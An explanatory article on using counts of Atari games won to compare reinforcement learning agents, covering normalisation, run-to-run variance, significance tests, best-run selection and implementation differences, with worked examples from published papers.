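# Counting Atari games won as a way to compare learning agents, and what such a count can and cannot establish

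## What is being compared when two agents play the Atari games?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it changes its choices to collect more reward. Much of the research on such agents uses video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and papers often summarize a comparison by counting the games on which one agent beats another. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025), for example, introduces an agent that outperforms an older one, Double DQN, on 47 of 57 games. Researchers now use the games to compare other kinds of system too. *AtariBench* (2026) ranks vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 20 Atari games, and finds that agents trained on a single game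 by reinforcement learning come first on 14 of the 16 games for which it had such agents.

The conclusions a reader can draw from a result like "A beats B on 40 of 57 games" depend on the many factors that go into each comparison.

### The software and the games

Agents play the games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built on Stella, an open-source emulator of the console (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The emulator produces 60 screens per second of play, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and accepts 18 joystick actions. For every game, the ALE has a little code that works out the current score and whether the game has ended. The reward at each step is typically the change in score since the last frame. An agent can therefore play Boxing and the shooter Zaxxon through the same interface.

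To test general competence, Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to represent problems in practice, and made by people with no stake in the experiment. Commercial games met all three conditions. They set aside five games for tuning their agents. For testing, they started from 381 titles on Wikipedia, narrowed these to 123 using criteria such as having a separate page and a single-player mode, and drew 50 at random, for a total of 55 games. DQN was the first well-known agent to combine reinforcement learning with a deep neural network. The first DQN paper used seven games, and the second, in 2015, used 49. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), which introduced Double DQN, added eight games to those 49 to make the now familiar 57, though some papers use 60.

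### From an episode to a row in a table

An episode is one playthrough. It starts when the ALE resets the game and stops when the game is over or a time limit is reached. Some games need the limit because they might otherwise never end. In Tennis, for example, an agent can go on forever by never serving. The score is the undiscounted sum of rewards in the episode, so a late point counts as much as an early one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that a high score does not guarantee good play, since an agent can get stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignore what a human would take to be the aim of the game. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the best of the non-planning agents that Bellemare and colleagues tried did nothing, and so gave away no points.

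A run is one complete, independent training of an agent on one game. An agent's name, such as "DQN", refers to a recipe made up of a network design, a learning rule and a list of settings. Each run starts from a fresh network and produces a different trained player, and a player trained on Boxing has had no training on Zaxxon. Five runs on each of 57 games produce 285 players that share one agent's name, so comparing two agents this way takes 570 runs.

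Those training runs take a lot of computation. Nagarajan and colleagues put each of their runs at 2 to 3.5 days on a graphics processor (GPU), and all their experiments together at 8 to 13 GPU years. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) found 17 algorithms with results for all 57 games on a website that collects benchmark scores, and only one came from a research group outside Google or DeepMind. The computation required has also reduced the number of runs. Bellemare and colleagues, whose agents were simple, could do 30 runs per game, with 500 test episodes after each. By 2021, 3 to 10 runs were the norm, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021).

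With one or two games, researchers would plot how the score rises during training. Nobody can take in 60 such plots for several agents at once, as Machado and colleagues note, so most papers report one number per agent for each game. These numbers go in a table of 50 to 60 rows, usually in an appendix.

### Why nobody adds up the column

The obvious next step would be to total each agent's column. Three rows from Bellemare and colleagues are enough to show the trouble. The three learning agents below share a learning method and differ in what they take in: BASS gets the colours in each part of a coarse grid laid over the screen, LSH a compressed code of the whole screen, and RAM the console's 1,024 bits of memory. (H.E.R.O. is a game about rescuing miners.)

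| Game | BASS | LSH | RAM | Random play | Human beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 15.5 | 10.5 | 44.0 | −1.5 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,458.8 | 3,835.8 | 3,281.1 | 712.0 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 2,069.1 | 3,365.1 | 304.3 | 0.0 | 820 |

Each game has a different winner among the three agents. The totals are 8,543 for BASS, 7,211 for LSH and 3,629 for RAM, so BASS looks best. Without H.E.R.O., LSH leads BASS by 3,376 to 2,085. Removing Boxing hardly changes the totals, even though RAM scored almost three times as much there as its nearest rival. The highest possible score in Boxing is 100, so an agent that went from random to perfect play would add about 100 points to its total, less than 2% of what BASS scores in H.E.R.O. A sum of raw scores therefore mostly reflects performance in games where scores run into the thousands.

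### The human-normalised score

The common remedy is to rescale each game so that random play counts as 0 and a reference human as 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Van Hasselt and colleagues list Zaxxon scores of 4,976.67 for DQN, 32.5 for random play and 9,173.3 for the human. DQN's normalised score is (4,976.67 − 32.5) / (9,173.3 − 32.5), or about 0.54, which means it got a little over half of the way from random play to the human score. The same calculation gives 0.77 on H.E.R.O. and (71.83 − 0.1) / (4.3 − 0.1), or about 17.1, on Boxing.

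That last figure should be treated with some caution. DQN did play Boxing far better than the human, but the 17 is so high largely because the formula divides by the gap between the human and random scores, which is only 4.2 points. The human reference is also just what a particular person happened to score. The beginner in the table above lost at Boxing, with −2, while the reference in 2015 was 4.3. The list in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) has 12.1, although both papers credit their figures to Mnih and colleagues, the team behind DQN. Using 12.1 in the formula lowers DQN's result from 17.1 to 6.0 for the same play.

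The formula also assumes that the human outscores random play, which is not always true. In a second set of tests by Van Hasselt and colleagues, where games began from positions a human expert had reached, the human reference score for Video Pinball was 15,641 and random play scored 20,452.

### The win count

Counting wins avoids the human reference altogether. Let $x_{A,g,n}$ be the score of agent A on game $g$ in run $n$, averaged over that run's test episodes, and let $\bar{x}_{A,g}$ be the mean of those scores over the $N$ runs. With $G$ games in the set, the win count is

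$$W(A,B) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\bar{x}_{A,g} > \bar{x}_{B,g}\,\right]$$

The bold 1 is an indicator that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. In the small table above, BASS beats LSH on two of the three games, so W(BASS, LSH) = 2.

By this definition, the new agent has 48 wins, 8 losses and one tie in the final scores of Nagarajan and colleagues. The tie is on Montezuma's Revenge, where neither agent scored a point. They report 47 wins because they compare each agent's average score over the whole of training, which is one of several ways to decide a win. Whichever way is used, the count shows which agent scored higher but not by how much. The new agent scored 46.1 against 1.1 on Bowling and 4,993.0 against 4,942.2 on Centipede, and each game adds one win to its count.

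A win count is a drastic form of normalisation. Bellemare and colleagues considered rescaling each game so that the worst algorithm in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only two algorithms, one gets 0 and the other gets 1 in every game, so each algorithm's total is its win count. Bellemare and colleagues noted that this score doesn't show how good the better algorithm is. Their example was Venture, where BASS got a 1 with 66 points, far below what a human scores.

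### Episodes, runs and games

Each of those indicators depends on two averages that would change if someone repeated the work. Three sources of variation matter, and they need different remedies.

The same trained player's score varies from episode to episode. The console had no source of randomness, so the same actions always lead to the same game. To keep agents from memorising a winning sequence, researchers add randomness, for instance by making the agent wait a random number of frames at the start or by having the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. Many agents also pick some of their actions at random. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three kinds of agent ten times each on five games and ran each trained player for 100 episodes. For one agent on Q\*bert, the scores formed two separate clusters, and the mean of about 2,425 fell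 between them, among the scores the agent was least likely to get. Running more episodes gives a more precise average for a player, and it takes little compute because it requires no new training.

Scores also vary between training runs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to chance in the game, exploratory choices during learning, the random starting values of the network, and small irregularities in how GPUs do arithmetic. Adding test episodes measures each trained player more precisely but does not reduce the variation between runs. In the Space Invaders results of Clary and colleagues, the two humps appeared only when they pooled the ten runs, so that variation came from training. The size of the variation depends on the game. Over 24 runs of one agent, Machado and colleagues report a mean score of 31.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2 on Freeway, and a mean of 2,232 with a standard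 deviation of 471 on Beam Rider.

Finally, results vary between games, so the choice of games affects any summary. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports a median normalised score for its agent of 127.5% over 56 games, and 21 percentage points higher over the 49 games that allow a comparison with older agents. Results on the 50 games drawn at random from 123 were evidence about all 123. Later papers mostly inherited their lists, and it is harder to say what population the 57 games represent. Scores on the 57 games are also related. Aitchison and colleagues found that scores on ten well-chosen games account for 80% of the variation in log-scaled scores across the whole set.

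The usual table gives one mean per agent per game, which shows how results differ between games but not between runs or episodes. Agarwal and colleagues complain that such tables often leave out standard deviations, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) remarks on the table for Agent57, a later DeepMind agent, because it includes them. When a table does include a "±", its meaning can vary. In the 2015 DQN paper, it is calculated over 30 test episodes, according to the blog post *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* (2017), whereas in the tables of Machado and colleagues it is calculated over separate training runs. Only variation between training runs bears on whether a new training run would produce the same winner.

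### Two ways to win 40 games

Suppose a table with one run per agent per game has A ahead of B on 40 of 57 games. A might win those same 40 games and lose the other 17 every time the two agents are trained. Or a fresh run of A might have a 70% chance of outscoring a fresh run of B on each game. If this chance, called the per-game win probability, is 70%, the expected count is 57 × 0.7 = 39.9, which also matches the table. The count would then be partly luck. If the games are independent, its standard deviation is about 3.5, and a repetition could easily give A 36 or 43 wins, on a different list of games.

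The two cases call for different decisions. In the first, someone who cares about one particular game should look up its row and pick the agent that won. In the second, that row is of little use, because A is probably the better agent on every game, including the 17 it lost. Real pairs of agents presumably fall somewhere in between, and a reader cannot work out where from mean scores alone. The table also gives no direct evidence about a 58th game, and the count of wins doesn't show whether A's wins were large enough to matter.

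## How is a game declared won, and where did the practice come from?

The formula for the win count gives each game to the agent with the higher mean score. Papers use other rules too, and the choice of rule can change which agent comes out ahead. Bellemare and colleagues printed results on five games for all five of their learning agents, next to the scores of their human beginner. (Basic is a simpler version of BASS, and DISCO tries to pick out objects on the screen.)

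| Game | BASS | Basic | RAM | LSH | DISCO | Human beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 860 | 862 | 943 | 987 | 755 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 579 | 594 | 509 | 422 | 156 |
| Boxing | 16 | −3 | 44 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 6,053 | 3,281 | 3,836 | 2,720 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 2,069 | 1,392 | 304 | 3,365 | 70 | 820 |

If the agent with the higher mean score wins each game, BASS beats LSH by three games to two. A threshold count gives an agent a point for every game on which it passes a fixed score, usually a human's. BASS passes the beginner's score on all five games and LSH on four. A paper can also compare all the agents at once and credit each game to the one with the best score, which is usually printed in bold. BASS and LSH then tie with two games each, and RAM gets the fifth.

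Under a stricter rule, an agent wins a game only if the difference in scores is statistically significant. On Asterix, Basic averaged 862 and BASS averaged 860. Basic wins if the higher mean decides, but a two-point gap could easily be luck, and a significance test would probably leave the game undecided.

### The paired tests in the original ALE paper

Bellemare and colleagues used the strict rule when they introduced the ALE. For each pair of agents and each game, they ran Welch's t-test, a standard check of whether two groups of measurements have different means when their spreads may also differ. The test statistic is

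$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/N_A + s_B^2/N_B}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is an agent's mean score on the game, $s$ the standard deviation of its scores and $N$ how many scores there are. Each agent had 30 runs per game, each with 5,000 training episodes. The test was two-tailed at the 99% level, so two agents with the same true mean would get a verdict on about one game in a hundred. Here are six of the ten pairs. The last column is what remains of the 55 games.

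| Pair | Games won by the first | Games won by the second | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASS and Basic | 32 | 18 | 5 |
| BASS and RAM | 29 | 20 | 6 |
| BASS and LSH | 36 | 17 | 2 |
| BASS and DISCO | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| RAM and Basic | 25 | 22 | 8 |
| RAM and LSH | 36 | 15 | 4 |

BASS won more games than it lost against each of the other four agents. Across all ten pairs of agents, the test left only 43 of 550 comparisons (about 8%) undecided.

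The large number of runs helps explain this. If the test compared each agent's average over 30 runs, and both agents' results had the same standard deviation across runs, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations would be enough for a win. With five runs per agent, the gap would have to be about 2.1 standard deviations, and with three runs about 3.8. The same test on a modern table with three runs per game would therefore leave many more games undecided, even if the agents differed just as much.

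Bellemare and colleagues warned that paired tests tend to "magnify small but significant differences". Each game is counted as a win, a loss or no verdict, so an agent that is reliably 1% better gets the same point as one that scores ten times as much. More runs don't solve this, because they make ever smaller gaps significant. With enough runs, nearly every game would be declared a win or a loss.

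### Why counting was attractive

The plain win count, as explained earlier, is the two-agent case of a rescaling that runs from 0 for the worst agent in the comparison to 1 for the best. Bellemare and colleagues called this inter-algorithm normalisation:

$$z_{g,i} = \frac{s_{g,i} - \min_j s_{g,j}}{\max_j s_{g,j} - \min_j s_{g,j}}$$

Here $s_{g,i}$ is the score of agent $i$ on game $g$, and the minimum and maximum are taken over all the agents. On Boxing the five agents range from −3 to 44, so BASS gets (16 + 3) / 47, or 0.40, and LSH gets 0.28. If BASS and LSH are the only agents, BASS gets 1 and LSH gets 0, so the same six-point gap in game score becomes a difference of 1 instead of 0.13.

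Bellemare and colleagues liked the bounded scale because a single game could dominate an average of unbounded scores. They had also normalised each game by the range of scores from 37 very simple policies, such as playing at random or repeating one action. On Zaxxon, the best of these policies got about 2 points. LSH's 3,365 points therefore become a normalised score of well over 1,000, which by itself adds more than 20 to LSH's average over 55 games. LSH looked far better than the other agents entirely because of Zaxxon, which would add at most one win in a win count.

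A few games can still dominate the mean when scores are human-normalised. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) considered the mean less informative for this reason in *Rainbow*, which combined six improvements to DQN in one agent. Their example was Atlantis, where agents score orders of magnitude more than humans do.

A count of head-to-head wins also avoids arguments over the reference player. Bellemare and colleagues noted that people often play without trying to maximise their score, and that they have prior knowledge a general-purpose agent lacks. They still recommended using inter-algorithm scores alongside other measures, because such scores are only relative.

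### Counting games above a human score

A threshold count supplies an outside standard. Bellemare and colleagues used a low one, the 37 simple policies, which their learning agents beat on 40 of 55 games. DQN's developers used a higher one, human play. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's own summary of the work, that DQN outperformed previous machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional player's level on more than half (29 games, according to the DQN paper).

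Those two counts measure different things, and only the count of 29 depends on a chosen threshold. DQN's normalised score on H.E.R.O. was 0.77, just enough for the game to be counted, but a threshold of 80% would have excluded it. Boxing also counted as one game, although its score was 17.1. Hessel and colleagues addressed the arbitrariness of a single threshold by using five, at 20%, 50%, 100%, 200% and 500% of human performance, and plotting how many games each agent had brought above each threshold as training went on. They wanted to see whether improvements in an agent's median score came from games it already played well or from games on which it used to fail.

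The best-known threshold count is Agent57's. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. The comparison agents included MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. The first four rows below are from the paper's summary table, with scores as percentages of the human reference. The last row is a tally of the paper's per-game scores.

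| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 51 |
| Mean, each game capped at 100% | 100.00 | 89.92 |
| Mean | 4,766.25 | 5,661.84 |
| Median | 1,933.49 | 2,381.51 |
| Games won head to head (Boxing tied) | 23 | 33 |

Agent57 leads MuZero by six games on the threshold count but trails it by ten on the win count. MuZero scored below the human reference on six games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Venture. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, and averaged 0.4 points on Venture, compared with the human's 1,187.5. MuZero lost all six games to Agent57 but won 33 of the other 51, in many of which both agents were far above the human. A few very high scores also raise MuZero's mean. Beam Rider, at 27,469% of the human reference, contributes about 480 percentage points.

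Agent57 is the better choice for someone who needs an agent that can learn any game in the set, and MuZero is better for someone who wants the higher score on most of the games. Some wins in both counts were very narrow. MuZero won Double Dunk by 23.94 to 23.93, and Agent57 won Seaquest by 21 points out of a million.

The same is true of Agent57's 57 wins out of 57. Skiing was the last game in which it passed the human reference, and it needed 78 billion frames of training to reach 101% of that score. On Private Eye it averaged 79,716 points against the human's 69,571, with a reported spread of about 29,500 around that average. For each game, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also used the highest value that the average of six runs reached during training. This makes a win more likely, since an average that rises above the human reference and later falls below it still counts.

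The number of games won also depends on how high the winning score is set. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that agents have "surpassed" humans only relative to a person with two hours of play. If world records replace that person's scores, no agent in its comparison averages even 80%.

Threshold counts remain common in work on the Atari 100k benchmark, which uses 26 games and allows each agent 400,000 frames of play, a little under two hours. Tables in these papers often end with a row labelled "# Superhuman". *Simulus* (2025) lists 13 games for its agent and 8 to 12 for the agents it is compared with. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) lists 12 for its agent. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), the new agent ties with two others at 11.

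This row and a win count can each hide differences that the other shows. In the *Simulus* table, all six learning agents score between 77.5 and 93.5 on Boxing, where the human reference is 12.1, so each gets the point. None gets it on Alien, where the best agent scores 984 and *Simulus* scores 687, against 7,128 for the human. A win count would treat Alien as a defeat for *Simulus*, while a threshold count ignores the difference between the two agents' scores.

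### What recent papers infer from games won

Researchers also still use head-to-head counts, most often as evidence that a new method works. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) modified an agent called PQN to make large networks easier to train. Over three runs per game, their version outperformed the original on 90% of 57 games, with a median relative improvement of 83%. They added that PQN is itself competitive with strong agents such as Rainbow, and took this to underline how effective the changes were. PQN's strength matters because the same win count against a weaker agent would be less impressive.

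A high count can also consist largely of small wins. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) uses a language model to guide how a learning agent explores. It improved DQN on 13 of 15 games over three runs, which the paper describes as "verifying its ability" to enhance existing algorithms. The score rose from 5.25 to 20.64 on Freeway, but only from 2.67 to 2.74 on Breakout. On Alien, the human-normalised score rose from 0.26% to 0.59%, which the paper lists as a 127% improvement, though both agents were barely better than random play. Three runs are too few to show that gaps as small as the one on Breakout are real, so the 13 wins are weaker evidence than "verifying" suggests.

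In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) changed how PQN represents its observations. They measured the area under the learning curve, which reflects both how quickly an agent learns and its final score. That area improved on 51 of 57 games, by 889% on average and 138% at the median. They used this count to argue that the improvements were "not driven by a small number of outlier environments".

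The count is a sensible way to show that the benefit was widespread, since a handful of exceptional games cannot produce 51 wins. The mean improvement of 889%, however, came mostly from the games with the largest gains. The median was 138%, so 29 of the 57 games improved by 138% or less, and the other 28 must have improved by at least 1,660% on average to bring the mean up to 889%.

Some papers report the size of the wins as well as the count. In *Short-to-Long*, Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) compared the improved PQN of Castanyer and colleagues with their own agent, which has extra networks that learn to predict rewards over shorter periods. They ran each agent four times, paired the two agents' runs by random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, and took the difference within each pair. They counted a game as improved if the median of the four differences was positive,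 which it was in 40 of 57 games.

They also counted again with a margin of 0.01 in human-normalised score. Their agent was ahead by more than the margin on 36 games, behind by more than the margin on 10, and within it on the other 11. Four of the 40 wins were therefore tiny, as were up to seven of the losses. The margin filters out trivial differences, which a significance test doesn't do, but it doesn't show whether a difference is due to chance, and it requires human reference scores, which a plain count doesn't. The median gain over all games was 0.049, so on a typical game the new agent's improvement was about 5% of the gap between random play and the human, which most readers would probably not guess from "40 of 57".

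A single win count also leaves out ties. If A beats B on 40 of 57 games, B won the other 17 only if there were no ties. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* reports wins, losses and ties when it compares a reproduced agent with a policy that relies on a frozen model of the game. The policy scored lower than the agent on 23 of 26 games, scored higher on one, and tied on Freeway and Private Eye.

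When several agents are compared at once, an average rank can show how well an agent did on the games it did not win. In *AtariBench*, the single-game agents came first on 14 of 16 games and had an average rank of 1.19. Their ranks therefore add up to 19, so they came second on one of the remaining games and third on the other.

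## How much does the count change when agents are retrained or measured differently?

A research group that trained both agents again from scratch on the same 57 games would probably report a different win count. How different depends on the per-game win probabilities, written $p_g$ for game $g$. The game adds 1 to the count with probability $p_g$ and 0 otherwise, so over many repetitions the count has the mean and variance

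$$\mathbb{E}[W] = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p_g, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(W) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p_g(1-p_g)$$

The variance formula assumes that luck on one game is independent of luck on another, which is reasonable because each run trains on a single game. It describes variation across repeated runs on these 57 games, not results on other games. A game with a 50% chance of a win adds 0.25 to the variance, the most any game can, so the standard deviation for 57 games is at most √(57 × 0.25), or about 3.8.

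Suppose A wins each of 30 games with probability 0.95 and each of the other 27 with probability 0.5. The expected count is 28.5 + 13.5 = 42, with the 13.5 coming from games that either agent is equally likely to win. The standard deviation is about 2.9, so a count anywhere from 36 to 48 would be unremarkable. The list of games won is even less stable than the count. If A wins game $g$ with probability $p_g$, the winner differs between two repetitions with probability $2p_g(1-p_g)$. Summed over all 57 games, this means the winner changes in about 16 games on average, though many of those changes cancel out in the count.

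The count also isn't an estimate of how many games A has a better than even chance of winning if both agents are run again.

| A's chance of winning | Games A is better at | Expected count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 30 games, 0.5 on 27 | 30 | 42.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 on all 57 | 57 | 34.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 on all 57 | 0 | 28.5 | 3.8 |

The agent in the second row is better at every game, yet its expected count is only 34, and about 6% of the time it would win fewer than half of the games. The agent in the first row is better at 30 games, but its count makes it look far more dominant. A reader who saw only the two counts would wrongly conclude that the first agent's advantage is more widespread.

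### Twenty-four runs against one

Published tables rarely allow anyone to estimate $p_g$. One exception is *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which Liang, Machado and colleagues investigated how much of DQN's success came from its neural network. Their agent, Blob-PROST, has no neural network and instead uses a simple linear method to learn how much weight to give each of a set of hand-designed features. These features record where coloured blobs are on the screen and the relative positions of pairs of blobs, both now and a few frames earlier.

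Liang and colleagues trained Blob-PROST 24 times on each of DQN's 49 games, using the same 200 million frames of training that DQN had received, and tested each trained player for 499 episodes. DQN's developers had trained their agent once per game. With 24 Blob-PROST scores and one DQN score for each game, there are several ways to decide who won. Liang and colleagues report the first two counts below, and the other two follow from their per-game results.

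| Blob-PROST score set against DQN's | Games won, of 49 |
|---|---|
| Best of the 24 runs | 32 (65%) |
| Middle run (12th best) | 21 (43%) |
| Mean of the 24 runs | 21 (43%) |
| One run picked at random | 20.3 expected (41%) |

So the same runs can show Blob-PROST clearly beating DQN or losing to it, depending on whether we count its best or middle run. The result also reverses if we count the games on which each agent reached 75% of the human score. Blob-PROST did so on 34 games in its best run and 20 in its middle run, compared with 29 for DQN.

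Counting wins by the middle run gives the same total as counting by the mean, but the games won are not all the same. On Up 'n Down, Blob-PROST averaged 12,197 points to DQN's 8,456, but its middle run scored only 3,717. A few excellent runs, the best of which scored 41,258, pulled up the mean. On Wizard of Wor, Blob-PROST's middle run scored just above DQN, while its mean was just below.

The 41% is the average, across 49 games, of the share of Blob-PROST's 24 runs that beat DQN. All 24 runs beat DQN on 6 games, none did on 17, and the runs were split on the remaining 26. These shares give the number of wins a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a paper that had trained Blob-PROST once per game would most likely have reported between 17 and 24 wins. That range doesn't account for variation in DQN's training, because every comparison uses the same single DQN run. A second DQN run could have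 changed the score to beat on every game.

This is the main reason Liang and colleagues call a principled comparison "essentially impossible" and their own measures ad hoc. The standard deviations published with DQN's scores measure variation across episodes, not training runs, and running DQN again would have taken too much computing time. On their processors, DQN processed about 20 frames per second, so a single run would take almost four months. A GPU would have cut that to about a week, but they would have needed several runs on each of 49 games.

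The two sets of scores also came from different procedures. DQN's training episodes ended whenever the agent lost a life, information about the game that Blob-PROST did not use. DQN's developers also reported scores from the best version of the agent they saw during training. Liang and colleagues conclude that Blob-PROST is competitive with DQN, "albeit likely slightly worse overall", which is about as much as the middle-run count supports.

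### Picking the best run or the best moment

Liang and colleagues included the best run to show what Blob-PROST was capable of, in case some of DQN's single runs had been lucky. But comparing the best of many runs with a single run heavily favors Blob-PROST. Suppose 24 runs of an agent were compared with one more run of the same agent. In each game, the single run would have a 1 in 25 chance of scoring highest, so the best of the 24 would win about 47 of 49 games. Blob-PROST's 32 wins by this method are therefore not impressive.

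Clary and colleagues explain that anyone who trains several copies of an agent and reports the highest score will, on average, report too high a score. The bias grows with the number of copies and the variability of their scores, so it favours erratic agents. If agents A and B have the same mean score but A's scores are twice as spread out, A's best of five will usually beat B's best of five. A win count based on best runs would then favour A only because its scores vary more.

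The agents that Clary and colleagues trained varied enough for this to matter. One agent's Breakout scores covered almost the whole range possible on the first level, although the usual summary, a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, looks very precise. On Seaquest, by contrast, ten training runs of another agent had similar score distributions. With only a few test episodes per player, variation between episodes could have been mistaken for differences between those runs. One remedy Clary and colleagues list is to test the chosen player again and report the new scores. This removes the luck of the original test, but the player is still the best of several, not a typical result of training the agent.

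Choosing when in a run to score the agent has a similar effect. DQN's developers tested their agent every 4 million frames over 200 million frames of training and reported the best of the 50 results. Liang and colleagues scored Blob-PROST at the end of training. On Up 'n Down, many of its runs improved steadily and then suddenly collapsed, and most had at some point scored far above the reported average. If DQN had similar collapses, its published scores would not show them.

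Machado and colleagues later reran both agents and found that the winner on Centipede depends on when the score is measured. Blob-PROST averaged 15,600 points after 100 million frames but 1,189 after 200 million, while DQN finished with 2,839. Blob-PROST wins if the agents are compared on their best scores or their averages over all of training, and DQN wins if they are compared on their final scores. Machado and colleagues recommend using the average of the last 100 training episodes, because an agent should keep what it has learned, and they suggest reporting that figure at several points during training. A late collapse may matter less to someone who can save the agent while it is playing well and stop training there.

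### Training for longer

Machado and colleagues followed their own advice and published scores after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, using 24 runs for Blob-PROST and 5 for DQN. Counting wins from their per-game means shows how much the count depends on when the agents are compared.

| Frames of training | Games on which DQN led Blob-PROST |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 12 of 60 |
| 50 million | 27 of 60 |
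| 100 million | about half of 60 |
| 200 million | 30 of 59 |

The change from 12 games to 27 is much larger than retraining alone would normally produce. With 60 games, the standard deviation of the count over repetitions is at most about 3.9, and that of the difference between two independent counts is at most 5.5. The change is also easy to explain, because Blob-PROST's features are ready from the first frame, while DQN has to learn what to look for on the screen before it can learn to play well. On Star Gunner, Blob-PROST scored about 1,000 points at 10 million frames and hardly improved after that. DQN scored 603 points at 10 million frames, 11,591 at 100 million and 39,270 at 200 million.

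An agent that leads at 10 million frames is the better choice when experience is limited, and a paper that reports only the 200-million-frame result doesn't show which agent that is. Neither end of the table is the right comparison in general, so a claim like "DQN beats Blob-PROST on 30 games" is incomplete without the training budget.

### Winning by memory

The most extreme case is an agent called the Brute, which some of the same researchers built to exploit the console's lack of randomness. It doesn't try to understand the screen. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried and the points each one earned, then replays the best sequence, occasionally making a random change to look for a better one. According to Machado and colleagues, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games in an earlier evaluation.

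To test whether that success depended on exact repetition, they had the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, a rule known as sticky actions. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay, but a memorised sequence goes wrong almost immediately, because the chance that ten changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. They compared the agents on five games after 50 million frames.

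| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute beats DQN on two of the five games. With sticky actions, it beats DQN on none, and its Space Invaders score of 148 is the same as the one Liang and colleagues list for random play. DQN's scores barely change. The Brute's 45 wins would probably have come out much the same if someone had repeated the experiment. They showed that it was good at finding action sequences to replay, but most readers would have taken them to mean something else.

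Starting each episode with a random number of idle frames, as DQN's developers did, is a weaker safeguard. The game remains deterministic after those frames, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well.

Determinism can also make ordinary agents look more consistent than they are. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) tests agents in the ALE with three starting seeds and four episodes per seed. The agents always take the action they rate highest, so the four episodes from one seed are often identical, and the twelve episodes may contain only three distinct playthroughs. Many games have a standard deviation of zero. Where this happens for both agents in a comparison, the paper reports the scores without a p-value because there is no variation from which to calculate one.

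### Different code under the same name

Retraining the same agent often means using someone else's code. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained five public implementations of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on 56 games with the same settings and five runs per game. Three of the implementations beat the human reference in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%. A new agent could therefore collect many more wins against PPO if its developers compared it with one of the two weaker implementations.

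Even the three strong implementations differed in places. The original from OpenAI allowed longer episodes than the other two, and it averaged 2,088,141 points on Atlantis. When Hundal and colleagues gave it the same limit of 108,000 frames, its average fell to 848,218, and a large win over both of the others became a narrow loss.

### Counting only significant wins

Because so many wins might be luck, a count could include only those that pass a significance test, but it would then depend heavily on the number of runs, as with the paired tests in the original ALE paper. The agent from the earlier example has a 60% chance of winning each of 57 games with one run. If both agents' scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, it leads by about 0.36 standard deviations on every game. The table gives its expected count under each rule, using a two-sided t-test at the 5% level.

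| Runs per agent per game | Wins by higher mean | Significant wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | no test possible |
| 5 | 41 | 4 |
| 24 | 51 | 13 |
| 100 | 57 | 41 |

The agents are the same in every row, but both counts rise with the number of runs. The plain count rises because averaging more runs makes the better agent more likely to score higher. The significant count rises from 4 to 41, but stays far below the true figure of 57 until the number of runs is very large.

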